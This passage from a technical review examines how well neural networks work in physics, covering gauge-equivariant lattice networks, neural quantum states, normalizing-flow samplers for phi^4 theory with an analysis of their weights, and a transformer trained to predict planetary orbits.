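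The two groups differed in their training targets as well as in symmetry. The L-CNNs learned from a separate value at every site, because they often failed to train on lattice averages. The ordinary networks learned from one average per configuration, because they did worse with separate values. On an 8 × 8 lattice, each configuration therefore gave an L-CNN 64 targets and an ordinary network one.

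### What the symmetry leaves open

Favoni (2024), in *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories*, lists some reasons training may fail even when a network could express the right function: too few examples, too many training steps, or an optimisation that gets stuck at a poor solution. Built-in symmetry helps by excluding every function that gives different answers for equivalent configurations. The training data are then needed only to select among functions that could be physically meaningful.

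That still leaves a great many. For the 2 × 2 loop, the medium-sized L-CNN had 1,305 parameters and could draw on 4,985 different traced loops, although the correct answer is a single one. For the networks that calculated 4 × 4 loops, Favoni and colleagues expect the number to exceed 10¹³. In SU(2), the question of which loops a trained network combines does not even have a unique answer, since any two matrices A and B satisfy

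tr(A) tr(B) = tr(AB) + tr(AB†)

and different combinations of loops can therefore be the same function.

Many tests have also used targets with a short, known formula. An L-CNN trained on 4 × 8³ lattices accurately predicted the topological charge, which measures how the field twists, on an 8 × 24³ lattice. The charge density is a sum of products of two plaquettes at the same site, so one bilinear layer can compute it exactly. *Applications of Lattice Gauge Equivariant Neural Networks* (2022) lists the topological charge among the "simple observables".

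*Gauge-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Lattice Gauge Theories* (Rayat, Li and Chern, 2026) used a more flexible design, in which sites and links both hold matrices and repeatedly exchange them with their neighbours. On SU(3), the gauge group of the strong force, the network explained 99.4% of the variance in the total action and 99% in the topological charge density. Rayat and colleagues present this as a test of whether a network can discover gauge-invariant structure by itself, but the input at each site already included the surrounding plaquettes. The action is a weighted sum of their traces, so a network that had found this formula would have made no error.

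In a harder test, they next placed fermions on a 20 × 20 lattice, where the particles hop from site to site along the links, and trained networks to predict the total energy and the particle density at each site. Both depend on loops of every size, and no short formula exists for either, so they computed the correct values by solving the quantum problem numerically for each configuration.

| Gauge group | Variance explained, energy | Variance explained, density |
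|---|---|---|
| SU(2) | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| SU(3) | 99.4% | 95.3% |

Networks with few layers did almost as well as deeper ones. Rayat and colleagues argue that even a few rounds of exchange link up long paths, so a shallow network can capture distant correlations. Small loops may also account for most of the variation. Wetzel and Scherzer's procedure, which restricts the range of the loops to find when accuracy drops, could distinguish the two explanations.

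Equivariant layers are unnecessary when the link variables commute, because the plaquettes and winding loops then describe the physical state completely. Rayat and Chern (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks in the Wilson Loop Representation*, therefore gave an ordinary graph network only these quantities. It explained 99.1% of the variance in the fermions' energy when the links were ±1, and 98.3% when they were phases. Rayat and Chern write the energy as a series in which one constant multiplies all single plaquettes and others multiply larger loops and combinations of loops. They regard the network as learning this series implicitly, but do not extract the constants, which would show how far the interactions reach. This approach is not available for SU(2) or SU(3), where no finite set of small loops describes the field completely.

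### Operators that nobody had written down

Wilson loops also measure the energy of a quark and an antiquark held a distance r apart. Two sides of the loop run through t time steps and represent the particles, and the two spatial sides create and remove the pair. The average loop is

Σ |cₙ|² e^(−tEₙ)

where Eₙ are the possible energies and cₙ measures how strongly the spatial side produces the state n. At large t only the lowest energy E₀ matters, but by then statistical noise has drowned the signal. Physicists therefore replace the straight spatial side with a blend of paths that produces mostly the lowest state. One common blend, known as smearing, follows a recipe chosen by hand.

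*Wilson loops with neural networks* (Bellscheidt, Brambilla and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivariant network to find the blend, and *Neural network interpolators for Wilson loops* (Mayer-Steudte, 2026) extends the method to excited states. The network starts from the straight line and every version of it with one plaquette inserted (72 detours for r = 3). Its layers add and multiply these paths while keeping the two endpoints fixed.

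Training needs no labels. The loss falls as the ratio of the average loop at time t to its value at time zero grows. This ratio is a weighted mean of the factors e^(−tEₙ), so it is largest when only the lowest state contributes. Because the sides in the time direction do not change, the network can change the weights |cₙ|² but not the energies. A poor blend therefore makes E₀ harder to extract but does not change its value.

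Mayer-Steudte trained the networks on 6,000 SU(3) configurations of a 20³ × 40 lattice. The estimate of the lowest energy was almost constant from the earliest times, which indicates little contamination from other states. It also reproduced the known potential between quark and antiquark. With ten outputs instead of one, the network also produced states whose energies matched those of the first two hybrids, in which the gluon field between the particles is excited.

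The energies were known from earlier work, but the best combination of paths was not. Mayer-Steudte uses the trained network as a new observable without working out which paths it weights most heavily. The weights could in principle be found, since the layers contain only sums and products and can be expanded into an explicit list of weighted paths. But each bilinear layer roughly squares the length of that list, and the final networks were built up through 11 or 12 insertions of new layers.

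## Quantum spins: networks that stand for a wave function

The networks in the previous sections analysed configurations that came from a known theory. A neural quantum state is instead a network that represents the physical state itself. Given a spin configuration, it returns the number that the state assigns to that configuration. For a large system nobody knows these numbers in advance, so there are no correct answers to train on.

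### Two spins, four amplitudes

A quantum state of several spins assigns an amplitude to every configuration. The squared size of the amplitude is the probability of finding that configuration in a measurement. Amplitudes can also be negative or complex. Two different states of two spins show why the sign matters:

| Configuration | "Minus" state | "Plus" state |
|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 0 | 0 |
| Up, down | 0.707 | 0.707 |
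| Down, up | −0.707 | 0.707 |
| Down, down | 0 | 0 |

Both states give the same probabilities for up and down. But in the Heisenberg model, a standard model of quantum magnets, the minus state has energy −3/4 and is the ground state (the state of lowest energy), while the plus state has energy +1/4.

Every added spin doubles the length of the table, so N spins need 2^N amplitudes. That is about 69 billion for 36 spins and about 10¹²⁰ for 400. A neural quantum state replaces the table with a function ψ(s) that has far fewer adjustable numbers. For two spins, with s = ±1 as in the Ising model, short formulas are enough:

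minus: (s₁ − s₂)/(2√2),  plus: (1 − s₁s₂)/(2√2)

### Training by energy

No state has a lower average energy than the ground state, so the energy itself can serve as the loss. Rigo, Wurst and colleagues (2026), in *Neural quantum states in condensed matter*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Draw configurations s by Monte Carlo, with probability proportional to |ψ(s)|².
2. For each one, compute the local energy Σ H(s,s′) ψ(s′)/ψ(s). The sum runs over the few configurations s′ that the energy operator H connects to s.
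3. Average the local energies, and adjust the weights to lower the average.

Suppose a network gives the two opposed configurations the amplitudes 0.8 and −0.6. In the Heisenberg model their local energies are −0.625 and −0.917. Their average, weighted by the probabilities 0.64 and 0.36, is −0.73, slightly above the true ground-state energy of −0.75. In the exact ground state both local energies would be −0.75, so their variance would be zero. The variance can therefore be used to check the network's state without a reference answer, but it can't single out the ground state, because it is zero for every state of definite energy, including excited ones such as the plus state.

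Carleo and Troyer introduced the method in 2017, in *Solving the quantum many-body problem with artificial neural networks*. Early versions often used restricted Boltzmann machines, which have a single hidden layer. Current networks are much deeper. A common benchmark is the J₁-J₂ model, a Heisenberg magnet in which interactions between diagonal neighbours compete with those between nearest neighbours. At J₂/J₁ = 0.5, conventional quantum Monte Carlo fails because positive and negative contributions cancel. Viteritti, Rende and colleagues used a transformer to reach an energy of −0.496732(1) per site on a 20 × 20 lattice, in *Approaching the Thermodynamic Limit with Neural-Network Quantum States* (2026). Extrapolating to zero variance gave −0.49684(1), which suggests that the transformer's energy was off by about 0.02%. A 6 × 6 lattice is small enough to solve exactly, and the network in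 *LaQX* (2026) came within about 0.000003 per site of the exact energy.

Viteritti and colleagues also applied their transformer to a triangular magnet with up to 42 × 42 spins, where about 450,000 weights represent roughly 10⁵³¹ amplitudes. Training used about 92 million sampled configurations, which is almost none of the total, and the network can be accurate on the rest only if its inductive bias suits the state. Part of that bias here is a learned length scale that makes nearby spins count for more than distant ones.

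### A wave function written as a polynomial

Döschl and Bohrdt (2026), in *Towards Interpretability of Neural Quantum States*, asked which correlations a network needs in order to represent a state. By a correlation they mean a product of spins within one configuration, and its order is the number of spins in the product. Any function of N spins is exactly a weighted sum of such products:

ψ(s) = c₀ + Σ cᵢsᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + … + c s₁s₂…s_N

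The two-spin minus state uses only first-order terms, and the plus state uses orders zero and two.

An ordinary network mixes the orders in its non-linear functions. The correlator transformer, which Suresh and co-workers had designed for classifying phases, builds them up one at a time:

1. It cuts the lattice into patches and forms weighted sums of the spins, which are first-order terms.
2. Each further layer multiplies the previous layer's output by another weighted sum of the original spins. This raises the highest order by one. The layer leaves out the non-linear function that a standard transformer would apply to the product.
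3. The last step averages the output of each layer, adds the averages with adjustable weights, and adds a constant.

A network that stops at order n cannot contain higher-order terms, but its layers can also contain terms of lower order than their own. Since s² = 1, multiplying a product by a spin it already includes removes that spin, so the fourth-order layer also contains second-order terms. Döschl and Bohrdt therefore trained separate networks with different cut-offs, each with about 20,000 parameters, and compared their energies.

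### Which orders mattered

Their first system was the Ising antiferromagnet on a 4 × 4 lattice, whose lowest-energy configurations are the two checkerboards. Correlations of first and second order are enough to identify its phases, but not to represent its ground state:

| Highest order | Share of all products available | Relative error in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | Did not reach the ground state |
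| 8 | 60% | About 10% |
| 11 | 96% | About 1% |
| 16 | 100% | About 0.1% |

Döschl and Bohrdt also calculated the lowest energy that any polynomial with a given cut-off could reach, to rule out poor training as the cause. The high orders are necessary because only 2 of the 65,536 configurations have a non-zero amplitude, and the polynomial's terms must cancel on all the others. If the two checkerboards have equal positive amplitudes, every even-order product has a coefficient of the same size.

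The experiment shows that the state is spread over many orders, and that their number grows with the size of the lattice. The sixteenth order is not especially important. It consists of a single product among 32,768 equally large terms, and leaving it out would raise the energy by less than 0.01%, well below the network's own error. If the checkerboards have opposite signs, the energy is the same and the state needs only odd orders, up to 15.

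The second system, the toric code, has spins on the links of the lattice, like the Ising gauge theory. Its energy depends on products of four spins, and its ordered phase has no local order parameter. Döschl and Bohrdt added a weak field and allowed only configurations that obey Gauss's law, which requires the four spins at every site to multiply to +1. With 32 spins, a first-order network already had an error of about 0.1%. Higher orders reduced the error slightly, but the improvement stopped at order 6.

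One reason is that without the field all allowed configurations have the same amplitude, so a constant would be enough, and a weak field changes this only slightly. A second reason is that Gauss's law makes many products of spins redundant. If s₁s₂s₃s₄ = 1, then s₁s₂s₃ = s₄, and a first-order term can replace a third-order one. To test this second reason, Döschl and Bohrdt removed the four-spin terms and kept only the field. Gauss's law leaves 17 independent spins, and an exact polynomial in those alone would need all 17 orders. Networks given all 32 spins still reached an error of about 0.1% with fewer orders, far below the error of the best possible polynomial of the same order in the 17 independent spins.

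The orders needed also depend on the axis along which we describe the spins. A state with every spin up along the z-axis needs all orders when described by z-values, but only a constant when described by x-values, because all its amplitudes are then equal. This state has no entanglement (quantum correlation between its parts), so needing high orders does not mean that the physics is complicated. But Döschl and Bohrdt proved that if the highest order is fixed, the entanglement of a region can grow only as the logarithm of its size, so strongly entangled states need higher orders on larger lattices.

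### From the readable network to ordinary ones

Many neural quantum states output the logarithm of ψ, and this changes the count. For the antiferromagnet, the second-order formula

ln ψ = −K Σ sᵢsⱼ

with the sum over neighbouring pairs, approaches the ground state as K grows. It is a Boltzmann weight at very low temperature. A network of this kind can therefore represent the state without ever forming a sixteenth-order product explicitly. Döschl and Bohrdt make the general point in an appendix: low orders in the logarithm can suffice if their coefficients are large.

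Döschl and Bohrdt also argue that ordinary networks produce high orders in ψ through large weights or through depth, and that the multiplications inside transformers make this easier. That may help explain why transformers represent quantum states well. They base this argument on expanding the functions in these designs, and did not analyze any of the large networks that hold the records.

The readable design reduces accuracy. With all 16 orders the polynomial could be exact, but the trained network was off by about 0.1%, which Döschl and Bohrdt attribute to its reduced complexity and limited number of parameters. The *LaQX* result for 36 competing spins corresponds to an error of about 0.0006%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a 4 × 4 lattice is an easy case, since a table of its amplitudes would have only about three times as many entries as the correlator transformer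 has parameters.

### Predicting amplitudes from examples

Each of these networks stands for a single state. *Foundation Neural-Networks Quantum States as a Unified Ansatz for Multiple Hamiltonians* (2025) describes networks that also take the couplings as input, so one set of weights covers a family of states. In *Generalization of Transformer-Based Neural Quantum States via In-Context Learning*, Qin, Qu and Hero (2026) gave a transformer examples instead of couplings. Its input is a list of configurations from an unfamiliar state with their correct amplitudes, followed by one configuration whose amplitude it must predict. The transformer uses the examples without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Unlike training by energy, this method needs labelled data.

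The simulations covered one family of Gaussian wave functions of a few particles, with randomly chosen correlations, and one family of thermal states of four or five quantum spins in a chain, with random temperatures, couplings and local fields. A thermal state is a mixture of quantum states, so for the second family the network predicted entries of a density matrix, the table that describes such a mixture. In both families, the error on new members fell with more examples and more layers, and rose with the size of the system.

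Qin and colleagues also proved that there is a transformer, with depth roughly proportional to the number of particles or spins, whose expected squared error falls at least as fast as √(log N/N), where N is the number of examples. They proved this by constructing a network that represents the amplitude as a weighted sum of fixed features. The network finds the weights by Lasso, a form of regression that favours small coefficients, and its successive layers carry out the steps of the Lasso calculation.

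The constructed network's weights contain a set of features and a fitting procedure, and all information about the particular state comes from the examples. Such a network could generalise across states without representing anything a physicist would recognise as a coupling or a temperature. The trained networks may work differently, for instance by estimating the temperature and couplings from the examples and computing the answer from those. The simulations measured only prediction errors, which could be low either way, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether training produces their construction. The test states also came from the same families as the training states, so the results do not show that the network works on a new kind of magnet.

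A normalised state of n spins has an average squared amplitude of 2^(−n), so when n is large, always predicting zero already gives a tiny squared error. The theorem's bound is then useful only if the constant in front of it, which depends on the family of states, shrinks about as fast as 2^(−n).

### Accurate energy, wrong state

The usual measure of a wave function's error is the infidelity, which is 1 minus the squared overlap with the exact state. For the two-spin state with amplitudes 0.8 and −0.6, the infidelity and the energy error are both 0.02. If the whole error lies in the first excited state, the energy error equals the infidelity times the energy gap to that state, and in this example the gap is 1. With a gap of 0.001, a network could converge to the excited state, giving an infidelity of 1, and still have an energy error of only 0.001. Conversely, as *Attention-Based Foundation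 Model for Quantum States* (2025) points out, a small infidelity can leave a large energy error if the wrong part of the state has very high energy.

On small systems, researchers can measure both the energy error and the infidelity. *DysonNet* (2026) reports results for 20 spins in an Ising model with long-range interactions and a transverse field, which flips spins. The energy error stayed below 0.001 throughout. The infidelity had a median of about 0.0003 but rose to about 0.01 in places near the phase transition.

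In a more extreme case, Döschl and Bohrdt trained a simple one-layer network on the 4 × 4 antiferromagnet with a transverse field. The network achieved a good energy but gave a non-zero amplitude to only 17 of the 65,536 configurations, although all of them have non-zero amplitudes in the exact ground state. The network had 17 terms, a constant and 16 single spins, and used them for the configurations that mattered most for the energy.

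The signs of the wave function can be tested separately. On a 6 × 6 triangular lattice, the signs from Viteritti and colleagues' transformer had an overlap of 0.999997 with the exact ones. A known formula for the signs, due to Huse and Elser, reached about 0.96 on the same lattice, but its agreement with the transformer fell exponentially as the lattice grew. The transformer's signs therefore follow some pattern that this formula does not capture and that nobody has yet written down.

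Large lattices have no available exact state to compare with, so physicists check whether other quantities settle as the energy improves. In the triangular magnet, the magnetisation kept falling during training. The final estimate for an infinite lattice was 0.148(1), whereas earlier methods gave values up to 0.27. Viteritti and colleagues conclude that less accurate wave functions systematically overestimate the magnetic order.

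A network can even get the type of order wrong. *Beyond Variational Bias* (Viteritti, Rende and colleagues, 2026) studied the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between sites and repel each other. It compared three transformers that differed only in the final step, which makes the amplitude change sign when two electrons swap places. Their energies on an 8 × 8 lattice agreed to within 0.3%, but one network's state had strong stripes of charge and spin, while another's had a superconducting order parameter about four times as large. Imposing the lattice's symmetries lowered all three energies and moved the networks towards the same state, with both stripes and superconductivity. This agreement is good evidence for that state, but not conclusive, because the networks share most of their design and their energies are still about 0.5% above the estimated true value.

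## Field samplers: reading physics from the weights

A neural quantum state gives the amplitude of any configuration, but physicists need a Monte Carlo simulation to draw the configurations. A normalizing flow draws configurations directly and gives the exact probability density with which it produces each one. Göbel and colleagues trained 361 flows on one simple field theory for each of six lattice sizes and looked for the theory's physics in the weights.

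### Slow simulations near a transition

A Monte Carlo simulation changes a configuration step by step, so each configuration resembles the one before. The autocorrelation time τ measures how long this resemblance lasts, so N steps are equivalent to about N/(2τ) independent samples. Near a phase transition, large patches fluctuate together, and small updates take many steps to change them. Physicists call this critical slowing down.

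Qian (2026) measured the effect in two dimensions at the critical coupling in *A few-parameter flow for lattice $\phi^4$ theory fitted by linear least squares*. The simulations used hybrid Monte Carlo, the standard method for lattice fields, which moves all field values together along a short simulated trajectory. For the size of the magnetisation, τ was 22 trajectories on an 8 × 8 lattice, 66 on 16 × 16 and 230 on 32 × 32. For the magnetisation with its sign included, τ was about 4,200 on the largest lattice, because the simulation must pass through improbable configurations to get from mostly positive to mostly negative field values. One independent sample then takes about 8,400 trajectories.

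Cluster algorithms, which flip whole patches at once, solve the problem in some simple models. But Gerdes, de Haan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Lattice Quantum Field Theories with Equivariant Continuous Flows* that no such method exists for lattice fields in general.

### From noise to fields

A flow starts from noise z, usually one independent normally distributed number per site, and turns it into a configuration φ = f(z) with an invertible function f. The density of the result follows from the change-of-variables formula

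q(φ) = ρ(z)/|det J(z)|

where ρ is the density of the noise and J is the matrix of derivatives of f. With a single site and φ = 2z, for example, the function stretches the line by a factor of two, so the density halves. An early example, given in *Machine-learning approaches to accelerating lattice simulations* (2025), is the Box-Müller transform, which turns two uniformly distributed random numbers into two normally distributed ones.

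On an 8 × 8 lattice, J is a 64 × 64 matrix. The determinant of a general matrix is slow to compute on large lattices, so many flows use coupling layers, which change half the sites by an amount that depends on the other half. This makes J triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. A continuous flow instead moves the field gradually from noise to a configuration, with a network computing the velocity at each moment.

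Training needs no examples, because physicists know the action S. The loss is the average of

log q(φ) + S(φ)

over configurations that the flow itself has produced. Apart from a constant, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target density p, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when q = p. The term S favours probable configurations, and log q penalises a flow that produces too few different ones.

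A trained flow is still only approximate, so physicists give each configuration the weight w = e^(−S)/q when they compute averages. The effective sample size is

ESS = (average of w)²/(average of w²)

and states what fraction of an independent sample each configuration is worth. If half the configurations have weight 1 and half have weight 3, the ESS is 4/5. If all the weights are equal, it is 1.

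A high ESS can also be misleading. Suppose that, in the ordered phase, a flow reproduces the mostly positive configurations perfectly but never produces a mostly negative one. All its samples then have the same importance weight, so the ESS is 1 even though half the distribution is missing. This failure, called mode collapse, leaves the loss only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 above its minimum, whatever the lattice size. In *Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows*, Gerdes and Cheng (2026) designed invertible functions that can give the magnetisation distribution two peaks, partly to prevent mode collapse.

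### How far flows have come

The ESS falls as the lattice grows, because small errors in many regions multiply. Gerdes and colleagues compared their continuous flow with an older flow built from coupling layers, on φ⁴ theories whose correlation length was a quarter of the lattice width:

| Lattice width | ESS, continuous flow | ESS, older coupling-layer flow |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 89% |
| 12 | 98.5% | 44% |
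| 20 | 96.6% | 8.3% |
| 32 | 91% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 66% | Not reported |

At the critical coupling, ESS can fall faster with lattice size than independent errors would explain. Qian's flow had an ESS of 0.90 on an 8 × 8 lattice. A 32 × 32 lattice contains 16 such blocks, so independent errors would give about 0.90¹⁶ ≈ 0.18, but the measured value was 0.013.

Researchers have developed flows for gauge theories, with the symmetry built in, and for theories with fermions. They have also applied flows to four-dimensional quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, but only on a small volume at fairly strong coupling, according to *Generalizable Equivariant Diffusion Models for Non-Abelian Lattice Gauge Theory* (2026). *Machine learning for lattice QCD* (Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that no machine-learning method was the default in large lattice calculations as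 of late 2025.

Hybrid methods have gone furthest towards realistic conditions. In *Ergodic topology sampling toward the continuum with Stochastic Normalizing Flows*, Bonanno, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2026) alternated ordinary Monte Carlo updates with small learned maps. They sampled the SU(3) gauge theory without quarks on lattices up to 50 sites wide in all four dimensions, with spacings down to 0.03 femtometres and an ESS between 0.34 and 0.40. For the topological charge, where standard simulations nearly freeze, the computation required grew roughly as the inverse spacing to the power 3.6, compared with about 7 for the standard algorithm. The hybrid needed less computation only at spacings below about 0.04 femtometres. Flows can also reduce noise in measurements on existing configurations. In *Variance reduction in lattice QCD observables via normalizing flows*, Abbott, Boyda and colleagues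 (2026) cut the variance by factors of 10 to 60, including in QCD with two kinds of quark.

### Weights as data

Göbel and colleagues worked with φ⁴ theory in two dimensions, where accurate flows are available. Its couplings are m², which multiplies φ² in the action, and λ, which multiplies φ⁴. They laid a 19 × 19 grid over a range of m² and λ that contains both the ordered and the disordered phase.

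Their flow has two parts. It begins by rescaling each wave pattern in the noise separately. The uniform pattern, whose size is the magnetisation, also passes through one of Gerdes and Cheng's invertible functions. A continuous flow follows, and the velocity of the field at site x is

Σ W K(t) H(φ_y)

The sum runs over all sites y, a set of fixed functions K of time t, and a set of functions H of the field. The functions H are φ itself and sines of φ with adjustable frequencies. W contains the weights. This continuous part has 19,689 adjustable numbers.

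Göbel and colleagues first trained a flow that takes m² and λ as extra inputs and covers a range of couplings. At each grid point, they then fixed the couplings and trained a separate copy for up to 1,000 further steps. They did this for lattices from 6 to 11 sites wide.

Different lists of weights can describe the same flow. W is a product of smaller arrays, and different arrays can give the same W, just as 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 give the same number. The sines can also appear in any order, and reversing the signs of both a frequency and its weight doesn't change the flow. Göbel and colleagues therefore converted every list to a standard form, with part of each array fixed and the frequencies positive and in ascending order.

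They analysed the lists with a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns by predicting one compact description from another:

1. One network compresses the 19,689 weights of a flow to 16 numbers, the weight embedding.
2. Another network turns the two couplings of the same flow into 16 numbers, and a third predicts the weight embedding from them.
3. Training brings prediction and embedding together, while a penalty makes each of the 16 numbers vary across the data. Without the penalty, all flows could get the same embedding.
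4. With these networks fixed, a decoder learns to turn the predicted embedding back into weights.

The last step makes it possible to generate a flow for couplings that are not on the grid.

For comparison, they compressed the weights with principal component analysis, an autoencoder, and a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to the compressed description. These methods did not use the couplings. A small network then learned to predict the compressed description from the couplings. To make the task harder, they built the main data set from two initial flows with different random starting weights, each covering half the range of m². The weights therefore jump where the two halves meet, although the physics does not.

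### Two dimensions from two couplings

The joint embedding had an estimated dimension of 2.01 ± 0.06, which matches the two couplings. The estimate is based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the distance multiplies that number by four on a flat sheet and by eight in three dimensions. The embedding formed a smooth sheet across the boundary between the two starting flows, and the Binder cumulant changed steadily along it, although training had not used that quantity. The autoencoder instead separated the flows into two clusters by their starting weights.

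The estimate of two dimensions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the predictor's output depends only on m² and λ, and the loss pulls the weight embedding towards that output. A perfect fit would put all 361 embeddings on a surface of at most two dimensions, whatever the weights contained. Göbel and colleagues had also removed a standard term in the loss that spreads the embedding over all 16 numbers. With this term restored, the estimate was still 2.36, but the surface was so curved that capturing 95% of its variance took about 13 directions instead of two.

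The data were also smooth from the start. Within each half of the range, every flow was a slightly retrained copy of one function of the two couplings, and Göbel and colleagues attribute the smoothness of the weights to this.

As a control, Göbel and colleagues randomly reassigned the couplings among the flows before training. The networks fitted the false couplings about as well as the true ones, with an R² (share of variance explained) of about 0.97. When tested on the true couplings, they scored 0.10 or less, compared with 0.99 for the original networks. The researchers take this as support for their method, but a network that has fitted the wrong answers for 361 flows is almost bound to fail when tested on the right answers for the same flows. The 0.97 is more informative, because it shows that the networks can memorise any assignment of this size.

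### A ridge along the critical line

In another test, which needs no embedding, Göbel and colleagues measured how far the weights move when the couplings change slightly. They computed the area in weight space that corresponds to a small square of couplings. If the weights reflect the physics, this area should be large near the critical line, where the distribution changes fastest.

They found such a ridge on the 8 × 8 lattice, but only in the part of the flow that rescales wave patterns. The area for the function that acts on the magnetisation had a correlation of 0.67 with the magnetic susceptibility, which peaks at the transition. The correlation was 0.51 for the scales of the other patterns. The weights of the continuous flow had no ridge and varied mainly with λ.

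So the clearest trace of the transition is outside the 19,689 weights used for the embedding. Göbel and colleagues left out the rescaling part because it hardly changes across the grid, and they report that including it made little difference to the embedding.

They explain the ridge by the growing correlation length, which the long-range parts of the flow have to capture. This is plausible, and the distribution of the magnetisation does go from one peak to two at the transition. But the rescaling part did not receive the couplings as input, so all its variation comes from the final training steps at each grid point. That training stopped once the ESS was high enough, so if flows near the critical line needed more steps, their weights had more time to drift apart, and the ridge could partly reflect how long the flows were trained. Flow quality did not dip along the line, so poor flows do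 not explain the ridge.

Qian's flow allows a more direct test of the same idea. It has only 16 terms, each chosen for a physical reason, such as the two peaks of the magnetisation or the products of neighbouring fields. Qian removed components and measured the ESS on a 16 × 16 lattice. The special treatment of the magnetisation made almost no difference in the disordered phase, but from the critical point onwards, replacing its two-peaked starting distribution with a single-peaked one lowered the ESS by a factor of 1.5 to 4. Göbel and colleagues report no comparable intervention, such as exchanging the magnetisation weights of two flows on opposite sides of the line.

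### An exponent from pairs of lattices

The most demanding test compares flows of different sizes. By finite-size scaling, two φ⁴ theories with the same λ on lattices of width L and L′ have nearly the same large-scale physics if

m′² − m_c² = (m² − m_c²)(L/L′)^(1/ν)

where m_c² is the critical value. For ν = 1, a theory 1.1 above the critical line on a lattice of width 6 has its partner 0.6 above the line on a lattice of width 11.

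Göbel and colleagues used the network trained on the larger lattice to embed the flows of both. They tried values of ν from 0.2 to 3.5, and for widths 6 and 11 partners were closest together at 1.00, the exact Ising value. At that value, they were 28% closer than flows with equal couplings. This result is less built into the setup than the two dimensions are, because the network had never received weights from the smaller lattice.

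Over all 15 pairs of lattices the picture is less tidy. The answer also depends on how one locates the critical line:

| Critical line from | Median ν | Range | 95% intervals that contain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the susceptibility | 0.98 | 0.55 to 1.53 | 5 of 15 |
| Crossing of Binder cumulants | 1.21 | 0.62 to 2.34 | 2 of 15 |

The intervals account only for the choice of grid points, so the true uncertainty is larger. Göbel and colleagues call the result broadly consistent with ν = 1 and do not present it as a measurement. The spread also includes 0.63, the value for the three-dimensional Ising model.

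They attribute the scatter to the small lattices and to errors in the critical line. Small size alone does not explain it well, because size effects should fade as lattices grow, yet the three pairs among widths 9, 10 and 11 gave ν = 0.55, 0.55 and 0.63 with the susceptibility line. Errors in the line matter more for pairs this close in width. Between widths 9 and 10, distances from the line shrink to 0.90 of their size if ν = 1 and to 0.83 if ν = 0.55, so a small shift in the line changes the estimated exponent a great deal.

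The critical line also comes from conventional observables, measured on sampled configurations. The exponent is therefore not a reading of the weights alone.

### Generating new flows

Göbel and colleagues also generated flows for 256 couplings between the grid points on the 6 × 6 lattice and measured their ESS:

| Method | Estimated dimension | ESS, weights in standard form | ESS, original weights |
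|---|---|---|---|
| Joint embedding | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Variational autoencoder | 4.88 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Autoencoder | 3.68 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Principal components | 2.34 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

With the weights in standard form, the joint embedding performed best by a wide margin. But someone who only wants good samplers doesn't need the standard form, and both autoencoders did better on the original weights than the joint embedding did on either version. Outside the training range, the autoencoder on original weights also did slightly better than the joint embedding at its best, with an average ESS of 0.61 against 0.56 when one coupling was outside and 0.42 against 0.39 when both were.

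Göbel and colleagues explain that the standard form makes the weights vary less smoothly with the couplings, which harms methods that try to reconstruct the weights. When all the flows came from one starting flow, the gap narrowed, with principal components reaching 0.95 and the joint embedding 0.98. The advantage is therefore specific to weights with jumps. The case for calling the joint embedding more readable rests on its geometry, since the methods that generated the best flows had less orderly descriptions.

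### Lattice theory as a test bed

Göbel and colleagues think their results support using lattice theory as a test bed for interpretability methods. They describe physics as a source of "natural synthetic data", complex enough to be interesting but with a known structure.

Such a test bed is most useful for exposing methods that fail. The autoencoders reproduced the weights well enough to generate excellent flows, yet the most prominent feature of their compressed descriptions was which random start a flow came from. Anyone comparing networks trained on photographs or text could likewise mistake an accident of training for a property of the data. In φ⁴ theory the mistake is obvious, because the physics has no jump at the boundary between flows from different random starts.

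Success on the test bed is harder to carry over. The joint embedding requires the couplings of every flow, but no short list of numbers specifies what a language model should have learned. The search for ν also used a scaling formula that physicists already had. Göbel and colleagues discarded training runs in which the embedding had collapsed to roughly one direction. They could recognise these runs as failures because they knew there were two couplings. In a system whose true dimension is unknown, such a run would look like a discovery that one number controls the system.

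They plan to extend the method to larger lattices and other theories, and hope it may eventually reveal features of systems that physicists do not fully understand. Before then, a blind trial would be useful. One group could train flows on a theory without disclosing its number of couplings, and another could try to find that number and the phase boundary from the weights.

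## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be without knowing why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers comets, tides and falling objects. In 2025, researchers trained a transformer to predict orbits and concluded from their tests that it had not learned anything like Newton's law. A second group then changed the training and found a representation of the gravitational force inside the network.

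### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They wrote every system as a sequence of positions, one week or six months apart. They divided each coordinate, which ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins. The network received each bin as a separate token, like a word in a text, with no indication of which bins were neighbours.

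The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned to predict a planet's next position from all the earlier ones. On new solar systems, it explained more than 99.99% of the variance. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

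In Newtonian mechanics, the future of an orbit depends only on its state: the masses, the relative positions and the relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues did not search the activations for this state. They tested how the network learned new tasks, on the reasoning that a few examples never determine the rest, so the way a learner fills the gaps shows its inductive bias. Their inductive bias probe works as follows:

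1. Invent a quantity that depends on the state in a simple way. For orbits, this was a weighted sum of the six numbers that describe the state.
2. Fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 examples of this quantity.
3. Record its predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 invented quantities, starting from the original network each time.
5. For many pairs of orbits, measure how similar the predictions are across all 100 versions. Compare this with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

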